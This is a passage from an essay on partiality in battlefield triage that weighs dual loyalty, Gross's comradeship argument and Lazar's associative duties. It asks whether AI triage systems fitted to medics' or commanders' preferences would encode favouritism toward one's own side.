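Participants favoured relatives on both scales, but more strongly when saying whom they would choose than when rating who deserved care. Some apparently expected to favour relatives more than they thought the patients' claims justified. A system fitted to a person's choices would copy the stronger preference. Blame had a larger effect than kinship, and the small difference between the homeless man and the man with a home could have been due to chance.

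Favoritism toward relatives also depended on the stakes. In another scenario, two patients needed help getting out of bed and risked falling. When that risk was only moderate, participants no longer rated the cousin as more deserving than the stranger. Navarick and Moreno also describe an earlier study in which a professor could help only one of two students, and people judged it morally better to help the stranger than a relative. An expectation of impartiality may therefore keep people from favoring relatives when little is at risk, but not when someone could die, which is the usual situation in battlefield triage.

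These results come from students with no stated medical or military role, and they concern partiality toward a cousin rather than a comrade. The patients in the emergency department were equally badly hurt, so the experiment did not test whether participants would pass over someone in greater need. It also could not show whether a clear rule would have restrained them, because they were told that there wasn't one.

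### What a system would learn from the records

Researchers on the In the Moment programme fit systems to people's answers to invented scenarios. A developer could instead train a system on hospital records, which are plentiful and describe real patients. The system would learn from decisions shaped by favouritism, orders and scarcity, and could not distinguish these influences unless the records gave the reason for each decision.

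If coalition hospitals had logged every civilian they refused, a model trained on the log would learn to refuse civilians whom insurgents had wounded. The hospitals refused them under an order, which might not appear anywhere in the model's data. If the commander withdrew the order, medics would stop following it, but the model would keep refusing these civilians until someone noticed and retrained it.

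The real registries have a different problem, which is that they omit the patients who were refused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 civilians arrive with the same kind of wound. The hospital admits the 100 who were hit by coalition fire, and ten of them die. It turns away the 100 who were hit by insurgents, and 40 of them die. The registry includes only the admitted patients, so the recorded death rate is one in ten. A system that used this rate to judge how dangerous the wound is would let such patients wait, even though four in ten die without treatment. The registry data can't reveal the error because nobody recorded the deaths outside the hospital.

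The rules also distort comparisons between the groups that appear in the records. If a hospital admits soldiers with all kinds of injuries, but civilians only when life, limb or eyesight is at risk, the average civilian in its records will be more severely injured than the average soldier. If those records describe injuries poorly, a model may treat being a civilian as a sign of severe injury. That could move a civilian with a minor injury up a list ordered by severity, or down a list that favours patients with better chances of survival.

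Some errors would not look like bias against anyone. A system trained on the Afghan pain-relief records might recommend ketamine more often for Afghan soldiers than for Americans with the same injuries. If medics had misjudged pain because of a language barrier, the system would repeat the mistake even with a patient who spoke perfect English. If they had sedated Afghans because they feared attack, the system would still recommend ketamine for Afghans more often in places where nobody had reason to fear one.

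Questionnaires avoid the problem of missing patients, but the answers can still reflect different motives. A medic who worked for years under eligibility rules may follow them when asked to choose between a comrade and a local civilian. Another may give the chest tube to the American, assuming that only the American will get good care afterwards. Both answers would raise an affiliation score, even if neither medic felt any special loyalty. Researchers could ask again after stating that no order applies and that both patients will go to the same hospital. If the medic still chooses the comrade, loyalty is a more likely explanation. Without such follow-up questions, developers risk mistaking a commander's old orders for the medic's own values and building them into a system.

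### Is practice evidence of what is right?

Experienced medics know things that written rules leave out. A triage system needs this knowledge, and past practice is a good place to find it. The tetanus decision depended on knowing that Americans would have another chance to get a shot, which a simple ranking by severity would not have included. Surgeons who considered what care a patient could get after discharge were also responding to a medical fact.

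Practice is much weaker evidence that partiality is acceptable. It varied, with one group of American staff giving scarce tetanus shots to Iraqis while another would have given the only chest tube to the American. Some hospital commanders made exceptions to eligibility rules that others enforced. Staff who put coalition troops first were often following orders, which shows little about whether they thought it was right. Some of the Canadians who worked under the eligibility rules found the results distressing.

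NATO's doctrine tells staff to treat patients according to clinical need. It presents the commander's power to limit care for non-combatants as a response to limited capacity, not as a matter of loyalty. If an AI system learned from periods of shortage to put coalition patients first, it would keep doing so when the hospital had beds to spare and the doctrine's reason for limiting care no longer applied.

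## Dual loyalty and the question of who the user is

Few of the Canadian military health professionals whom Williams-Jones and colleagues interviewed described a conflict between loyalty to the army and loyalty to patients, but a direct order can create one. *Doctors with Borders* (Dunford, 2023) discusses a real case from Iraq that the military ethicist Edmund Howe published. The only surgeon at a small clinic received an enemy soldier who would die without immediate surgery. A helicopter was bringing an American soldier who also needed an operation to survive, and the clinic could operate on only one of them. The highest-ranking officer there, who was not a doctor, ordered the surgeon to wait for the American, but the surgeon saved the enemy soldier.

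### What dual loyalty means

Dunford takes a definition of dual loyalty from a 2002 report by a working group of Physicians for Human Rights, an American advocacy organisation. Under this definition, dual loyalty is a "clinical role conflict" between a health professional's duties to a patient and obligations to a third party, such as an employer, an insurer or the state. The obligations can be "express or implied, real or perceived", so a surgeon who wrongly believes that a commander expects favouritism has a dual loyalty, just like one who has been ordered to show it.

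Other definitions are wider or narrower. Schmitz (2026), in *Just War and the Virtuous Physician*, requires only simultaneous obligations that might conflict, which would cover every military doctor all the time. Wilson, in *Dual Loyalty*, adds that the conflict can violate the patient's rights. NATO's *Military Healthcare Ethics* (2025) includes loyalty to colleagues as well as to the organisation. Dual loyalty in this sense can lead to two kinds of partiality, because clinicians may favour patients by affiliation out of loyalty to comrades, or by mission value out of loyalty to the chain of command.

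An ordinary conflict of interest differs from dual loyalty because only one side of it is a duty. A surgeon who owns shares in a bandage company has no duty to increase its sales, and can sell the shares or let a colleague choose the bandages. The surgeon in Iraq had duties both to obey lawful orders and to care for the patient, and could not give up either one as easily.

Sidel and Levy, in *Physician-Soldier*, use the broader term "mixed agency" for any situation in which a doctor has obligations to others as well as to the patient. Civilian doctors are in this situation when the law requires them to report syphilis to health authorities or gunshot wounds to the police. The Centre for Military Ethics notes that prison doctors, occupational physicians and healthcare managers have divided obligations too. Mixed agency is often harmless. An army doctor who cures a soldier's fever helps both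 the soldier and the army, and has a dual-loyalty problem only if the army wants the soldier back before the fever has gone.

Sidel and Levy point out that civilian doctors can usually escape such a conflict by referring the patient to someone else or resigning. The only surgeon in a military clinic can do neither.

### Can a doctor serve an army?

The World Medical Association holds that medical ethics is the same in war as in peace. The health lawyer George Annas also thinks military doctors should always put the patient first. Dunford attributes the main argument for this view to the physician Edmund Pellegrino. The argument is that healing is medicine's defining purpose, so medicine has its own morality, which takes priority over conflicting loyalties. In *Whose side are you on?*, Michael Reade adds that impartial care serves the nation, for example by building good relations with the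 country where the army is operating.

"Patient first" is less helpful when the choice is between patients. It tells the surgeon in Iraq to disregard the officer's rank, but both soldiers needed the operation. The surgeon could choose the soldier who had already arrived, but the choice would then depend on the speed of a helicopter. NATO gives a harder example, in which medical staff have legal orders not to give local people emergency care because doing so could set off violence that would do far more harm. A doctor who always put the patient first would have to treat them anyway. A defender of the rule could reply that the people the violence would hurt also matter, but then the rule is no longer simply loyalty to the patient in front of the doctor. Even so, NATO's example justifies the order by the harm it prevents, so it doesn't support favouring one's own side.

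Sidel and Levy conclude that nobody can properly be both a doctor and a soldier, because a doctor must put the patient's welfare first and a soldier must put the fighting force and obedience first. They also argue that doctors who wear the uniform and live with a unit come to see its members as "us" and the enemy as "them", whatever the Geneva Conventions require. They cite Swan and Swan, who wrote in *Military Medicine* that American combat care had traditionally put US casualties first, allies second, civilians third and enemies last. Swan and Swan wanted to change this, but Sidel and Levy doubt that doctors whose main duty is to preserve their own force's strength would do so.

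Their example of what happens to doctors who resist is Captain Howard Levy, an army dermatologist (not the Levy who co-wrote the chapter). In 1967 he refused to teach dermatology to Special Forces aidmen, because they were mainly combatants. A court martial sentenced him to three years in prison.

If doctors were kept out of armies, someone would still have to treat the wounded near the fighting. Gross, cited by Dunford, objects that civilian doctors would lack the necessary military training. Separation might also achieve less than Sidel and Levy hope. A civilian surgeon would not have to obey the officer in Iraq, but might feel just as close to the members of a platoon after six months with them.

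Madden and Carter, in *Physician-Soldier*, a chapter in the same textbook, reply that the values of the two professions are not very different, since both exist to serve society and expect sacrifice from their members. This may explain why a good person could join both, but the surgeon in Iraq can't use it to decide which soldier to save.

### Rules and advice, or character

Others accept that the conflict is real and try to manage it. The 2002 working group proposed guidelines and institutional mechanisms. A workshop in September 2008 examined the problem for American military health staff and produced the Institute of Medicine's *Military Medical Ethics*. NATO now expects staff to challenge and report pressure to act unethically. *A Military Health Care Ethics Framework* sets out a method, developed for NATO policy, in which a group identifies the problem, analyses it from the patient's,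 clinical, legal and military or societal perspectives, combines the results and decides.

In *A Proposed Ethic for Military Medicine*, Beam and Howe propose that military physicians are doctors first but must give military needs absolute priority in cases of military necessity. Howe applies this to Burma in the Second World War, where commanders sent soldiers with malaria and high fevers back to battle. According to Dunford, Howe thinks the doctors were right to comply because they could not judge the military situation. When the army has little to gain and the soldier would suffer serious harm, Howe wants doctors to use their discretion.

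These procedures help least in urgent triage, because a group can't work through four perspectives while a patient bleeds to death. The method also doesn't specify how much weight each perspective gets, so two groups could apply it correctly and disagree. Howe's rule has a different weakness. If doctors cannot judge military necessity, they have to take the commander's word for it when assessing the commander's own order.

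The Dutch scholars Peter Olsthoorn and Myriame Bollen see dual loyalty as mostly a test of integrity, in which a person knows what is right but is under pressure to do something else. In a real dilemma, the person has strong duties on both sides and does not know which should prevail. In one of NATO's examples, a medic may have to treat an enemy before a close friend. This is a test of integrity because NATO is clear that the medic must decide by clinical need alone, and the difficulty is in doing it. Schmitz also looks to character and conscience for the answer.

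But integrity cannot settle cases where the right answer is unclear, such as when two patients have equal needs. Relying on it also leaves individual medics to suffer the consequences of bad orders, as Howard Levy did. Bricknell and Smart (2026), in *Military Healthcare Ethics*, warn that military health staff risk moral injury, lasting distress after an experience that threatens a person's beliefs about right and wrong. An army that treated every conflict of loyalty as a test of character would have less reason to fix the orders that cause such conflicts.

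### The physician as fighter

Dunford argues that the surgeon in Iraq faced no dilemma and should have obeyed. Even in civilian medicine, Dunford says, an eye doctor is not neutral between a patient and the patient's tumour. Doctors are not impartial either, since a family doctor with one free place should give it to someone who is ill rather than healthy. They also sometimes have to cause harm, as surgeons do when they cut. Dunford concludes that doctors are fighters whose weapon is medicine, and that they differ from soldiers only in their kind of enemy, its location and their weapons. A military doctor has also sworn to fight the nation's enemies, so on this view both roles are forms of fighting on the same side and do not conflict.

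This changes the order of triage. On the doctor's own side, soldiers who need the least treatment to return to battle go first. Enemy casualties usually come after them, even when some are worse hurt. Among the enemy, those in most urgent need go first because they are the least likely to fight again. Dunford makes an exception for an enemy likely to have information that could save lives or shorten the war. Dunford also argues that a country needs its own soldiers to come home able to work and raise families.

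For the four casualties in the earlier example, Dunford's order would put the lightly wounded drone operator first and the prisoner last. Treating the operator first is the choice with the fewest expected survivors.

The comparison between doctors and soldiers does not support this order. A doctor who prefers a sick person to a healthy one is treating by medical need, which is what defenders of impartial care want. An eye doctor takes the patient's side against the tumour, and by the same reasoning a surgeon should take a wounded enemy's side against the wound. Dunford concedes that medical partiality does not settle who should be treated first when everyone needs care. The order therefore depends on the soldier's oath, and Dunford avoids the dilemma only by assuming that the oath outweighs the duty to a patient, which was the original question.

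Dunford's view also conflicts with current law, and Dunford suggests that Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention may need updating. An army that wanted a triage system to follow Dunford's order of priority could not present that order as an interpretation of the existing rules.

### Whose preferences the system follows

All these positions concern people who have duties. An AI triage system has settings but no oath, so the conflict of loyalties passes to whoever chooses the settings. Developers cannot avoid the conflict by promising to align the system with "the user", because several people and bodies could be the user and they may want different things. In the example of the four casualties, they might choose as follows:

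| Whose preferences the system follows | Aim | Treated first |
|---|---|---|
| A medic who believes in medical need | Most survivors | Prisoner (A) or allied soldier (D) |
| A commander who puts the unit first | Protect the unit | Rifleman (B) |
| A commander who needs drones in the air | Complete the mission | Drone operator (C) |
| An armed force that follows NATO's written doctrine | Meet clinical need | Prisoner (A) or allied soldier (D) |
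| The patients | Their own survival | Each would probably choose themselves |

No single setting could satisfy all four patients, and none of the programme's published examples measures what patients want. The table also shows that a commander and the armed force can disagree. A commander who favours the unit may be departing from the army's doctrine, so a system aligned with its military user could still violate the orders that user has received from superiors.

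The argument from trust depends on the medic and the user being the same person, as they were in McVay's evaluation. If a commander's preferences determine the system's settings and an impartial medic has to use it, the system may match the medic's values poorly, and the evidence suggests the medic would then trust it less. An army therefore can't justify a commander's affiliation setting on the grounds that medics trust systems that share their values.

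Software does not live with a platoon, so a triage system that has not been fitted to a medic could be free of the partiality that Sidel and Levy worry friendship creates. Fitting the system to a medic who has come to favour the platoon would introduce that partiality.

### A commander's setting and a medic's objection

Suppose a commander gives an aid station's system a high affiliation target, and the medic on duty believes in treatment by need. The prisoner and the rifleman arrive together, with the same chances as before. The system puts the rifleman first, which again lowers the expected number of survivors by 0.20.

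The commander can argue that commanders are responsible for their unit's lives, that soldiers owe something to their comrades, and that commanders already limit who receives care. The last point is true, but NATO's guidance separates admission from treatment. Once a patient has been admitted under the eligibility rules, staff must act with "complete impartiality". The prisoner is already at the aid station, and the army has a legal duty to provide care. An affiliation setting would apply the commander's preference during treatment, where NATO's guidance rules it out.

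The commander may still have a good reason to record that the patient is a prisoner. NATO accepts that staff need to consider a casualty's population group when deciding what type of care to give and where to send the patient. A prisoner may need a guard or a bed in a different hospital. The system can use affiliation for these purposes without using it to decide who goes first.

The medic therefore has the better case, but whether this helps the prisoner depends on what the system controls. If it only gives advice, the medic can treat the prisoner first and report the setting. If it also assigns the surgical team, the rifleman may be in the operating theatre before the medic can object.

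The medic could also be the partial one. Ten of the Israeli medics in Dakar's survey would have treated their comrades before a more seriously injured Palestinian. A commander who set the system to follow medical need would be right to resist those medics' preferences. Neither the medic's closeness to the patient nor the commander's rank is enough to settle who should prevail. How far a system should follow any user's preferences depends partly on what those preferences are.

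### The right to refuse

Article 16 of Additional Protocol I protects medics who refuse an unethical order. An army may not punish anyone for medical work compatible with medical ethics, whoever benefits from it. It also may not compel people doing medical work to act against medical ethics or to refrain from what those ethics require. Reade takes this to mean that professional ethics has priority over any other requirement, including the duties of an officer. The article covers orders like the one given to the surgeon in Iraq, at least if medical ethics required the surgeon to treat the patient who was there.

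*The legal framework applicable to insecurity and violence* (2014) explains that the protection covers anyone engaged in ethical medical work, not only staff whom an army has assigned to medical duties. A soldier with limited medical training who relied on an AI system, as in one of DARPA's examples, would therefore have the same right to refuse as a surgeon. But the soldier would probably find that right harder to use, having less knowledge to challenge the system and perhaps no professional body to turn to.

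The United States has not ratified the Protocol, although the ICRC lists a similar protection as a customary rule. In 2011 an American defence official asked the Defense Health Board how much latitude medical staff should have to refuse procedures or operations on ethical grounds (the Board's report is *Ethical Guidelines and Practices for U.S. Military Medical Professionals*). Under NATO's firmer 2025 guidance, armies must never punish health staff for doing their duties in line with legal and ethical norms, or put them where they cannot follow their conscience.

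These protections depend on someone receiving an order. In Iraq, the officer had to tell the surgeon to let a patient die, and the surgeon could refuse. Suppose the officer had instead chosen a high affiliation setting a month earlier, and the system had reserved the operating theatre for the American as soon as the helicopter's passenger was reported. Nobody would have asked the surgeon to abandon the enemy soldier, because the theatre would already have been unavailable. The setting might still break the rule on the order of treatment, but it would be hard to argue that the officer had compelled the surgeon.

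Refusal protects patients because a bad order normally needs many people to cooperate. Suppose one medic in five would refuse to treat the rifleman before the prisoner. In 100 such cases, 20 prisoners would go first, and the expected number of survivors would be 20 × 0.20 = 4 higher than if every medic obeyed. A setting that the medics can't see needs only one person's approval, so those four lives would be lost. The commander would also never have to give the order aloud or hear anyone object.

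This loss matters only when the setting is worse than the medics' own judgement. If the system follows medical need, stopping medics from overriding it protects prisoners from partial medics. But it also stops medics from correcting the system's medical mistakes, which is a reason to let them refuse even a well-chosen setting.

### Inspecting a setting before use

A defender of fitted systems can reply that a written setting is easier to control than a medic's conscience. Nobody can read a medic's private judgement in advance, and even the medic may not know how strongly they will favour comrades when a friend is bleeding. A lawyer or ethics committee can examine an affiliation target and reject it before deployment. Reviewing the target early also removes one objection to managing dual loyalty through independent advice, which is that a committee is far too slow to help during triage.

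This is an advantage if the reviewers can block the setting and do not answer to the commander who chose it. They would also have to run test cases such as the prisoner and the rifleman, because an affiliation target alone does not show how far the system will put loyalty above medical need.

Inspection can't fully replace refusal, because reviewers approve a setting for the patients they expect. They might allow a high affiliation target at an aid station due to receive only friendly troops, believing it would do little harm. If prisoners then arrived, the medic on duty could be the first to notice the problem, but only if the system showed that affiliation had changed the order.

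## The case for treating one's own side first

Reviewers who approved an affiliation setting would need to justify letting loyalty affect the order of care, especially since the law of war forbids it. The best-known moral argument comes from Michael Gross, who defended the bed condition in the coalition's eligibility rules by appealing to the duties people owe friends and comrades.

### From comradeship to priority

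Gross argued in *Comradery, community, and care in military medical ethics* (2011), and has argued several times since, that a medic may treat a comrade before an enemy, and sometimes before an enemy who is worse hurt. In a platoon of 40 or 50 soldiers, teamwork grows into trust, loyalty and a readiness to make sacrifices for one another, and Gross holds that these ties are no different from those between friends or relatives. Friends and relatives have special duties to each other, which is why nobody expects parents to look after other people's children before their own. Gross argues that such duties can outweigh impartial justice when there isn't enough care for everyone.

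It is less clear how much worse an enemy's wounds can be before the enemy should be treated first. In 2011 Gross wrote that compatriots may sometimes go first "regardless of the severity of their respective wounds", but he later set limits. If the injuries are equal, a medic may favor a comrade only after every impartial criterion has failed to break the tie. If the comrade has a slight wound and the enemy may die, the enemy goes first, because people should rescue a stranger from great danger when it requires only a reasonable sacrifice. Between these extremes, Gross thinks a medic may sometimes save one comrade instead of two or more enemies, or a comrade's limb instead of an enemy's life.

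In the earlier example of four casualties, the rifleman (B) and the prisoner (A) could both die if left waiting, so Gross would probably let a medic from the rifleman's platoon treat the rifleman first. B gains 40 points from going first and A gains 60, so the medic would have to weight B's points more than 1.5 times as heavily as A's. Choosing one comrade over two enemies with the same wounds takes a weight above 2. Treating a comrade's minor wound, which gains 2 points, before the prisoner's would take a weight above 30, and Gross rejects choices of that kind. An affiliation score doesn't include this weight, so a system that had only the score could not keep within Gross's limits.

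### Why relationships create duties

In *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, the philosopher Seth Lazar explains how comradeship could create associative duties, which a person owes to someone because of a morally important relationship. He argues that a good friendship is valuable in itself, and that people respond properly to its value only if they give a friend's interests more weight than a stranger's. Among soldiers, the value lies in shared experience, teamwork and the risks they take for each other. Lazar limits the claim to good relationships. Some units bully their own members, and group loyalty contributed to atrocities in Vietnam.

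Lazar distinguishes two ways a duty can be strong. Its *stringency* is how much the person with the duty must give up to fulfil it. Its *gravity* is how far it outweighs other moral claims, such as those of strangers. A medic who crosses open ground under fire to reach a friend is meeting a stringent duty. Triage depends on gravity, because the person who loses out is the prisoner who waits, not the medic. The many accounts of soldiers risking their lives for each other therefore don't show that a medic may treat a comrade first.

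Lazar illustrates gravity with an imaginary case. A woman has one missile, which can deflect either a meteor about to kill her daughter or another about to kill five strangers. Lazar thinks she may save her daughter, and is inclined to think she must. To model her reasoning, Lazar gives each stranger's life a weight of 100 and adds 110 for letting that stranger die, for a total of 1,050 for the five. The daughter's life counts double, at 200, and letting one's own child die adds 900, for a total of 1,100.

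Lazar says the numbers are arbitrary, but they give the daughter more than five times the weight of any one stranger, which shows how much depends on the closeness of the relationship. Lazar doesn't say whether a comrade counts for as much as a child. Gross holds that even the chance to save many strangers does not override a soldier's duty to save a compatriot's life, which comes close to saying that a comrade does.

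### Which soldiers are comrades

Gross's argument is most convincing for a medic who lives with the platoon, but most military doctors do not know the soldiers they treat. Bobier and Hurst also favour putting one's own soldiers first, yet in *Battlefield Triage* (2024) they think it unlikely that the physician and the wounded soldier are friends. The American who got the only chest tube in Gross's workshop was imaginary, and nothing in the case suggested that the participants had served with him.

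Joshua Armstrong, an Australian Army medical officer, and Lachlan Hegarty defend comradeship on much the same grounds as Gross, drawing as he does on the ethics of care, a branch of moral philosophy that starts from relationships instead of general rules. But in *An Ethics of Care Perspective on Care to Battlefield Casualties*, Armstrong and Hegarty hold that the duty to comrades weakens quickly as the relationship becomes more distant. A medic owes it to members of the same team or section, but not to someone who merely shares the medic's nationality or serves in the same force.

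Their main example also shows how hard it is to isolate loyalty. A stranger stabs one of two brothers, runs into the road and is hit by a car. The uninjured brother can help only one of the two injured people, and Armstrong and Hegarty say he should start with his brother. Most people would agree, but the stranger is also the attacker, so loyalty and merit both favour the brother. Far fewer people would put the brother first if he had a shallow cut and the car had hit a passer-by who was bleeding to death.

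Allies complicate any attempt to use Gross's argument to rank patients by uniform. In 2011 Gross put compatriots ahead of allied soldiers as well as enemies, and the patient who lost the chest tube was an ally. But a medic who has patrolled with an Afghan interpreter for six months may have a closer bond with the interpreter than with an American from another battalion.

Lazar's work suggests how the duty could extend to strangers. In his example, the members of a village's 100 families each fight off raiders to protect their own relatives, and later appoint the best fighters as guards. Lazar argues that the guards may act on the villagers' duties to their families, and that armed forces do the same for a whole society. A surgeon who has never met a wounded soldier could likewise act on the duties of the soldier's parents and friends.

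This makes the surgeon a representative, who must keep to the terms of the appointment. If the villagers told the guards to protect their families and to feed any prisoners, a guard could not justify letting the prisoners starve by citing the villagers' love for their children. States that joined the Geneva Conventions have similarly instructed their medical services to care for wounded enemies.

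### Giving more to one patient and less to another

Lazar thinks a duty to help a friend sometimes includes permission to hurt someone else, although it usually does not. Lazar argues that a mother may deflect a meteor heading for her daughter even though it will then kill an innocent bystander. In Lazar's model, the reasons for saving the daughter outweigh the reasons against killing the bystander by 1,100 to 1,000. Lazar acknowledges that most philosophers disagree, and does not extend the permission to killing someone as a means of saving another, such as for their organs.

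Gross's argument does not need this disputed step as long as the medic is only choosing whom to help. If neither patient has been treated, the choice resembles the one between the daughter and the five strangers, since the medic fails to save the prisoner but does not attack him.

Captivity makes the comparison less exact. A stranger in the path of a meteor is in danger whether or not the woman is there. An army that holds a wounded prisoner may have cut him off from medics on his own side who would have treated him. If it has, leaving him until last is closer to harming him than to failing to rescue him. But if his own side had already abandoned him, capture did not deprive him of care.

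Interrupting treatment is worse than delaying it. Gross reports anecdotal evidence that surgeons who have begun treating an enemy would not stop when their own wounded arrive, and agrees that they shouldn't. Gross considers withdrawing care akin to murder and argues that starting treatment creates a new relationship with its own duties. Gross also holds that comradeship never excuses abject neglect of an enemy. A triage system that followed Gross would need a rule to protect patients already in treatment. Otherwise, it would rank patients again whenever a new casualty arrived, and could move a surgical team from a prisoner to a comrade in the middle of an operation.

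### Whether the medical role cancels the duty

Emergency doctors must not treat their own daughters before strangers who are worse hurt. Gross accepts that associative duties have little place in peacetime medicine, but thinks they matter much more in war. If the medical role overrides a doctor's bond with a daughter, it is hard to see why it should not also override a medic's bond with a platoon mate, which is no stronger.

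One possible explanation is that military medics never took on the civilian role. Gross (2007), in *From Medical Neutrality to Medical Immunity*, distinguishes two meanings of medical neutrality: impartiality between patients and immunity from attack. Gross thinks only immunity describes military medical staff today, since their job is to keep an army fit to fight.

The ethicist Daniel Messelken argues in *Conflict of Roles and Duties* (2015) that medical staff have immunity because of a special role, which also obliges them to stay out of combat and treat all the wounded equally. On this view, army doctors have to justify only departures from that role. Like Sidel and Levy, Messelken worries about how life in a unit affects doctors. Gross considers the closeness of unit life a source of duty, while Messelken considers it a reason to distrust the doctor's judgement.

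One of Lazar's own examples suggests that a person's role can limit what loyalty permits. In Bruce Springsteen's song "Highway Patrolman", a police officer lets his brother escape to Canada after a killing. Lazar thinks a private citizen may let his brother go but an officer may not. The comparison with triage is imperfect because the brother, unlike a wounded comrade, deserves the harm he is spared.

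Scarcity does not explain the difference between peace and war either. Messelken (2023), in *Medical rules of eligibility*, notes that doctors select patients differently when resources run out. But scarcity gives them a reason to select by medical benefit instead of severity, not a reason to select by friendship.

The best explanation may be Sidel and Levy's point that civilian doctors can hand such a conflict to a colleague. The emergency doctor therefore does not have to choose between being a good parent and being a fair doctor, while a medic alone with a wounded friend and a wounded prisoner has nobody who can take over. This would justify more leniency towards a lone medic, but not towards a surgeon in a hospital with several others on duty.

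### When both armies favour their own

Soldiers on both sides of a war form friendships. Lazar accepts that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause can also have duties to protect each other from wrongful harm. If comradeship permits one army's medics to treat prisoners last, it also permits the enemy's medics to treat that army's captured soldiers last.

Suppose two armies each have an aid station with two wounded patients, one of their own soldiers and one prisoner from the other army. The prisoner has A's chances of survival from the earlier example (80% if treated first, 20% if not), and the soldier has B's (90% and 50%). The table gives the expected number of survivors among one army's two wounded soldiers, one at its own station and one held prisoner.

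| | The other army treats by medical benefit | The other army favours its own |
|---|---|---|
| This army treats by medical benefit | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| This army favours its own | 1.70 | 1.10 |

Whatever the other army does, this army gains 0.40 expected survivors by favouring its own. But if both do so, each ends up with 1.10, instead of the 1.30 it would have if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A medic who wants as many comrades as possible to survive, including the captured ones, therefore has reason to support a rule of impartial care that binds both armies. Lazar describes a similar argument for the ban on attacking civilians: states would agree to it to protect their own people, and each violation weakens the trust the rule depends on.

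Gross stresses that friends help each other without expecting repayment, so a defender of comradeship could reply that the duty to a wounded comrade doesn't depend on what the enemy does. But soldiers also owe that duty to a platoon mate held in an enemy camp, and his treatment may depend on how his own side treats enemy wounded.

Reciprocity is a limited reason for impartiality. A single medic's decision will rarely change what the enemy does. An army that takes many prisoners but has few of its own soldiers captured has less to gain from mutual impartiality, and an enemy that murders its captives offers nothing in return. Reciprocity also gives no reason for impartiality between patients with equal chances of survival. If all four soldiers had A's chances, each army would expect 1.00 survivors whether both sides favoured their own or both tossed a coin.

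### A choice with no blameless option

Bobier and Hurst consider a tie in which a compatriot and an enemy reach a medical facility on a remote Pacific island with similar gunshot wounds to the abdomen, and the only physician has time to stabilise one of them. They call this a moral tragedy, a situation in which even a good person, through no fault of their own, has to do something seriously wrong.

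Bobier and Hurst trace the conflict to solidarity, which they treat as a virtue of groups whose members share goals, trust one another and feel that they belong. The physician belongs to two such groups, the medical profession and the army. Solidarity with the profession calls for a random choice, while solidarity with the army calls for treating the compatriot. Bobier and Hurst think a coin toss would harm the army more than favouritism would harm medicine. If soldiers learned that a comrade had died because of a coin toss, morale might fall, and the army would seem to have broken its promise of mutual aid. The physician might also suffer more distress. Patients at home, however, would understand that war is different and would probably not lose trust in doctors. Bobier and Hurst add that soldiers who risk their lives for a society may have a special claim on its care.

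Bobier and Hurst conclude that treating the compatriot is the "least bad decision", but that it still wrongs the enemy soldier and the physician should regret it. Gross thinks medics should feel no compunction about it. They object that he overlooks the physician's ties to the medical profession and to humanity.

Their account fits the experience of people who face such choices, but its practical conclusion depends on predictions about morale and trust, and they offer little evidence for these. Morale could also suffer if soldiers expected to be treated last when captured. The two options may not be equally tragic, since only the coin toss gives the prisoner a chance of going first. The injuries in their case are also equal, so their conclusion does not support treating B before A.

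### Whether a machine can act on a medic's loyalty

Even if comradeship permits some medics to favour a friend, that permission might not extend to software. On one view, special duties belong to the people in the relationship, and a triage system has no comrades. The ethics of care strengthens this view. Armstrong and Hegarty criticise even doctors who treat enemies well but with emotional detachment, because they hold that treatment without a relationship is not care. Software is detached from every patient, so by their standard it could rank the rifleman first, but not out of care for him.

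The opposing view is that an agent can act on someone else's duties. A trustee may spend a dead parent's money on that parent's child even when other children need it more, and needn't feel any affection for the child. Lazar's example is a bailiff, who may collect a debt only because the creditor has a right to the money and has authorised the bailiff to act. Some duties are hard to delegate. A father has reason to bring up his son himself rather than pay someone else to do it. But Lazar argues that when a loved one's life is in danger, what matters is that somebody saves them. It therefore makes little difference whether the surgeon who treats the rifleman is his friend.

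Lazar adds that the agent must accept the authorisation, which software cannot do in the way a bailiff can. The objection is not decisive, because a medic can use the system as a tool, and a tool does not have to accept authorisation. The trustee view is therefore the stronger one, but principals can hand over only permissions they already have, and most uses of an affiliation setting would exceed those permissions.

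#### The rifleman and the prisoner

The argument is strongest when a medic at the platoon's aid post has served with the rifleman for a year and uses a system fitted to the medic's own answers. Even then, the system would probably have a record of who belongs to the unit but not of who is friends with whom. It would give the same priority to the rifleman, a replacement who arrived yesterday and a sergeant who had bullied the medic for months. On Lazar's account, the medic may have no associative duty to the replacement or the sergeant.

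The case is weaker if the answers came from someone else. In DARPA's example of a support hospital, the system follows the senior surgeon, who may never have met the rifleman. In its example of a model built from many triage experts, perhaps none of them has met the rifleman either. The setting would copy the strength of their loyalty to their own comrades and apply it to a stranger.

An army could instead try to act as the principal, on behalf of the rifleman's friends and family, as Lazar's village guards do. But it would then be bound by its promise to treat prisoners according to medical need. It would also be choosing for every aid station, which makes the argument from reciprocity stronger against the army's setting than against a medic's choice. If the enemy learned of a setting used across a whole force, that could change how it treats prisoners, while one medic's favouritism would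 hardly do so.

People who are permitted to favor their own side are also free not to. A medic allowed to treat the rifleman first might see that the prisoner is a frightened teenager and treat him instead. Bobier and Hurst accept that two virtuous people can choose differently when a tragedy has no clear answer. A fixed affiliation setting could make the same choice every time, without anyone at the bedside deciding whether the friendship justifies the delay in that case.

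An impartial system could instead set the order of treatment for the lone medic, who, unlike the emergency doctor, has no one else to make the decision. The medic would still treat the wounded but would not have to choose against a friend. If isolation is what excuses a medic's partiality, a working triage system removes much of the excuse. Better estimates of injury would also weaken another of Gross's grounds for leniency, that medics in the field often cannot tell whose wounds are worse.

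#### The ally and the prisoner

The allied soldier (D) and the prisoner have identical chances, so treating the ally first does not reduce the expected number of lives saved. But the medic is not a comrade of either, so Gross's argument gives the medic no reason to prefer D, and there is no friendship for a machine to act on. The medic does have a bond with the rifleman, but acting on it reduces the expected number of lives saved.

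The ally's friends and family have duties to him, but they have not authorised this medic or this system to carry out those duties. Allied governments may have agreed to look after each other's wounded, but that agreement is a promise, and the medic's government has also made a promise about prisoners.

Bobier and Hurst come closer to supporting priority for the ally. They set the triage of allies aside, but mention that an allied soldier may receive the same priority as a compatriot because of group membership. Their worry about morale could also apply to a coalition whose troops learned that a random number had put an enemy ahead of one of their own. A machine could consider morale as easily as a person could, because that requires no friendship with the patient. But the reason for treating D first would then be the coalition's ability to keep fighting, not loyalty to D.

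## The case for treating mission-critical personnel first

Priority based on mission value does not depend on friendship or a shared uniform. The drone operator (C) is treated first even if the medic has never met C, and a medic's best friend who will spend months in hospital gets no priority.

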